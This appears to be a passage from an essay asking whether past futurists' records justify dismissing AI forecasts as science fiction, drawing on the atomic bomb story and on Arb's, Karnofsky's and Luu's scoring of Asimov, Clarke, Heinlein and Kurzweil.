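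Shalizi finds that that period had every feature people expect of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially, but so unpredictably that even geniuses could not extrapolate it. Human life, thought and social organisation changed beyond recognition. Railways and the telegraph removed old limits of distance and time. In place of a superhuman machine, Shalizi offers markets and bureaucracies, which process information on a vast scale, keep expanding into more of the world, and operate without regard to the people who make them up. He doesn't claim they are intelligent in the way people are.

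He calls this a "semi-crank pet notion", but it illustrates the point about labels well. Readers who would laugh at such a list in a forecast may accept it in an account of the nineteenth century.

His end date is harder to defend, because the fastest growth in output came after it. In 1918 most American homes still had no electricity, and penicillin, nuclear weapons and the computer were still to come. The comparison with AI is also loose. A market or a ministry works only as fast as the people in it can think, whereas AI forecasters expect machines to do the thinking and the change to take years rather than a century. Shalizi's first feature also counts against their forecasts. If geniuses could not extrapolate technology through the last singularity, there is little reason to trust anyone's dates for the next one.

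### Whether people used to expect more

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, noticed when reading history that people between 1900 and the 1970s seemed readier than people now to believe that the future could be radically different. After the First World War, serious people discussed banning war. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a working week of fifteen hours within a century. Winston Churchill pressed the British government to convert the navy from coal to oil, and Shlegeris can think of hardly any recent politician known mainly for such thinking. (Churchill did commit new battleships to oil after he took charge of the navy in 1911, but Admiral John Fisher had campaigned for it for years.)

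Shlegeris thinks educated Americans now assume the future will be much like the present, mostly because the changes they can see have slowed. Someone who was 50 in 1945 had watched old empires collapse, communism take power in Russia, and cars, radio and tanks arrive. A 50-year-old American today has seen the internet and the smartphone arrive, which may matter as much but are easier to ignore. Shlegeris suspects people of the earlier period would have found claims about AI more believable.

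If he is right, an educated person in 1900 might have been less astonished by the coming century, which would weaken the first premise of the argument from history. The evidence from the 1920s suggests that many people wanted to read bold forecasts, but not that they believed them. Popular Science's *How predicting the future shifted from fiction to fact* describes "To-Day and To-Morrow", a British series of more than a hundred short books about the future. Futurologists of the 1920s and 1930s foresaw genetic modification, wind power, video phones and artificial wombs, but these ideas seemed like science fiction when they first appeared.

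Nobody surveyed opinion about the future in 1910, so Shlegeris has to rely on what he has read. People still read Keynes and Churchill partly for their unusual ideas, while the many contemporaries who expected nothing special left less to quote.

Many of the replies to Shlegeris disputed his explanation. One listed things biologists have learned to do in the past fifty years, such as sequencing DNA, editing genes and turning ordinary cells into stem cells. Others answered that none of this changes daily life, whereas a family's first car did. People may also overlook a change that removes something bad, such as a vaccine that prevents an illness.

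A second objection was that today's 50-year-olds have seen a great deal: the end of the Soviet Union, the attacks of 11 September 2001, the crash of 2008, a pandemic and a large war in Europe. Some people also pointed out that radical forecasts are still common. Activists predict climate catastrophe, politicians in both American parties warn of national collapse, and leading AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio say AI could kill everyone. Shlegeris had anticipated part of this, and he thinks people who call climate change apocalyptic mostly picture a somewhat worse version of the present.

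Other replies accepted the difference but explained it differently. Nazism, Stalinism and Maoism gave utopian thinking a bad name. The median age of Americans has also risen from about 30 in 1980 to about 39, and older people may prefer to hear that things will stay the same. People in the 1950s expected flying cars and robot servants, and their disappointment may have made later generations more cautious.

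This last explanation fits the record of forecasts fairly well. After reading predictions from 1903 to 1970, the writer Dan Wang concluded in *Technological predictions* that most of those made before 1950 came true and most later ones did not, except in communications. Gordon describes a similar pattern in the economy, with rapid progress until about 1970 and slower progress afterwards outside computing. Forecasters in both periods may have assumed that the pace of change around them would continue, and only the earlier group was right. If so, their success depended more on whether the pace held than on how strange their ideas sounded.

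### Atomic bombs and flying cars

People often cite nuclear energy as an example of science fiction that came true. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. He got the details wrong, since his bombs burn for days instead of exploding all at once. But he had read that radioactive atoms release enormous amounts of energy for their weight, and he saw that someone might use that energy to make a weapon.

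On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". His reason was that physicists split atoms by firing particles at them and nearly all missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had read Wells's novel the year before, saw a report of the speech in The Times. He soon thought of a way round the problem. If one neutron could split an atom that then released two more, the reaction would keep itself going, though he didn't know which element would do this.

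In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin that neutrons split uranium. The size of the effect was then easy to calculate. Splitting a uranium nucleus turns about 0.09% of its mass into energy, so by *E* = *mc*², a kilogram releases 0.0009 × 9 × 10¹⁶, or about 8 × 10¹³ joules, about as much as 20,000 tonnes of TNT. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Leo Szilard had helped to write, warning President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book imagines Roosevelt dismissing the letter because he remembered the idea from H. G. Wells.

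Rutherford was right about the method he knew but wrong to rule out all others. Calling Wells's novel "science fiction" in 1914 would have misled people, but so would believing all of it, since it also has atomic engines driving cars and aircraft in the 1950s.

People choose this example because they know how it ended. Flying cars, Moon bases and household robots sounded no stranger, but they failed for different reasons. An American engineer, Moulton Taylor, flew a car with detachable wings in 1949 and won official approval for it in 1956, but he built only about six because too few people wanted one. *Futurism's Track Record* describes futurists as often too optimistic about dates and poor at telling which working inventions will sell.

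Moon bases weren't built mostly because nobody would pay for them. Asimov predicted that by 2019 people would be back on the Moon "in force", and *Isaac Asimov's view of the future of 2019* (2019) lists the mines, observatories and solar power station he expected there. With household robots, the problem was technical, and nobody knew how to solve it. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Sixty years later, robots that can do general housework have barely reached the market.

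### Scoring the futurists

A list of examples can support either side, so it is better to check all of a forecaster's predictions and count how many came true. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to do this for Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of science fiction. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for being right. *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) concluded that the predictions "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

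Arb collected about a third of the three writers' non-fiction and ignored their novels. The scorers marked each prediction as right, wrong or unclear, and rated its difficulty from one to five. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions about events at least thirty years ahead. The last column here shows the first column's figures recalculated with unclear results counted as misses.

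| Share correct | All predictions | Only what technology could do | Difficult predictions | All, with unclear results as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% of 52 | 73% of 15 | 48% of 21 | 35% of 66 |
| Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 58% of 24 | 40% of 325 |
| Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 6% of 17 | 28% of 67 |

The difficult predictions are closest to what people mean by science fiction, because they went beyond any existing trend or were oddly detailed. Asimov and Clarke got about half of them right. Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a crewed expedition in preparation, but he wrongly expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein got one of his seventeen difficult predictions right, and some of his other successes were easy, such as predicting that there would be no time travel.

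Karnofsky finds a similar rate for *The Year 2000*, a well-known 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in which about 45% of the forecasts proved accurate. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* reports that about 80% of the book's forecasts were correct in computing and communications, and half or fewer in every other field, which is much the same pattern as Wang's.

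Dan Luu, a software engineer, judged the record of futurists much more harshly the same year. Linch (2022), who shared Luu's essay on a forum, summarised it as arguing that this record is "overall quite bad". Luu scored people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that Kurzweil was right on 4 of 59 predictions (7%), the physicist Michio Kaku on 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon on 10%.

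Some of the gap comes from the choice of people. The futurists Luu discusses mostly made their names with a single big idea, such as accelerating progress, and applied it to everything. Kurzweil is the only one whose record Karnofsky also discusses.

Luu also scores more strictly. He reads each prediction as written, counts a near miss as a miss and doesn't score anything vague. He objects that Arb gave Asimov credit for a passage that only asked questions about computers in sport, and for saying that pollution would become more apparent. Treating every unclear result as a miss lowers the three writers' combined score only from 44% to 37%, so near misses alone can't explain the gap. Luu accepts that the three would still be well ahead of his futurists if near misses counted as misses. Discarding the three writers' vague successes as well would lower their score further.

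Kurzweil's accuracy score depends heavily on how his predictions are marked, even allowing for the different lists of predictions. His supporters credit him with 86% accuracy. Karnofsky cites a project in which volunteers judged Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019 and rated 52% of them plainly false. Across all the volunteers' votes, 12% were "true". Luu instead averaged the votes on each prediction, and only 3 of 105 came out as true. But averages tend towards the middle, and only 32 came out as false.

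Other scorers also disagree. In *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions*, John C. Wright calls Heinlein's forecasts for 2000 "bold and accurate", while an earlier critic had thought them laughable. Vice notes that NPR judged Asimov's 1964 predictions "right on" and Business Insider called them "spot on", both more favorable than Arb's scores. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used an AI model to score one of Asimov's articles. The model's scores matched Arb's on seven of the ten predictions that both had identified, and its scores were generally harsher.

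How strictly to score a forecast should depend on what the score is for. Kurzweil expected telephones that translate conversations in the early 2000s. Luu marked this wrong in September 2022, when he found such translations comically bad. By the end of 2025, Apple and Google both sold phones that could translate calls live. People who had dismissed the idea as science fiction were wrong, as were those who had planned on having it in 2005. The forecast of a century of change in a decade is largely about timing, so Luu's strictness seems more appropriate for judging it than Karnofsky's generosity.

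None of these rates is the probability that a particular AI forecast is true, because the people scored chose what to predict and many of their predictions were easy. But the rates for Asimov and Clarke are far too high to justify dismissing a forecast just because it sounds like science fiction. Kurzweil's rate is low enough that a futurist's confidence isn't sufficient reason to believe a forecast.

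### What to check instead

Asking how the change would happen is a better first test of a forecast than asking how it sounds. Before 1938, a believer in atomic bombs could explain where the energy would come from but not how to release it. After the discovery of fission that year, engineers had a process they could test, and the remaining doubts were about how much uranium they needed and whether anyone could produce it. Forecasts of fast change from AI propose that machines will do the work of researchers, which is more convincing for software than for drugs or factories.

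Measured trends can show that a forecast is wrong, which is more useful than dismissing it as fantasy. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year annually. Luu puts the actual rise at about 0.3 years annually worldwide, much of it from poorer countries catching up, and 0.2 in the United States. METR has measured rapid progress in AI, but mostly on software tasks, and there is no comparable trend for science as a whole.

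The forecaster's record is also worth checking. Luu found that the people who predicted well knew their subject in detail and reviewed their mistakes, though he chose them from memory because he thought they had done well. Karnofsky expects today's AI forecasters to do better than Asimov, because they spend thousands of hours on their reports, practise estimating probabilities and say how uncertain they are. He isn't a neutral judge, since Open Philanthropy employees wrote some of those reports.

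Luu replies that a careful-looking probability can still depend on a guess. In one of the models Karnofsky relies on, the chance of transformative AI ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how far the price of computing falls, and Luu thinks the estimate of that fall was poorly supported.

Short-range predictions would help settle such disputes, because readers can judge a forecaster without waiting fifty years. Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind *AI 2027* have published several predictions for 2027 to 2029, which readers will be able to grade as strictly as Luu graded Kurzweil's.
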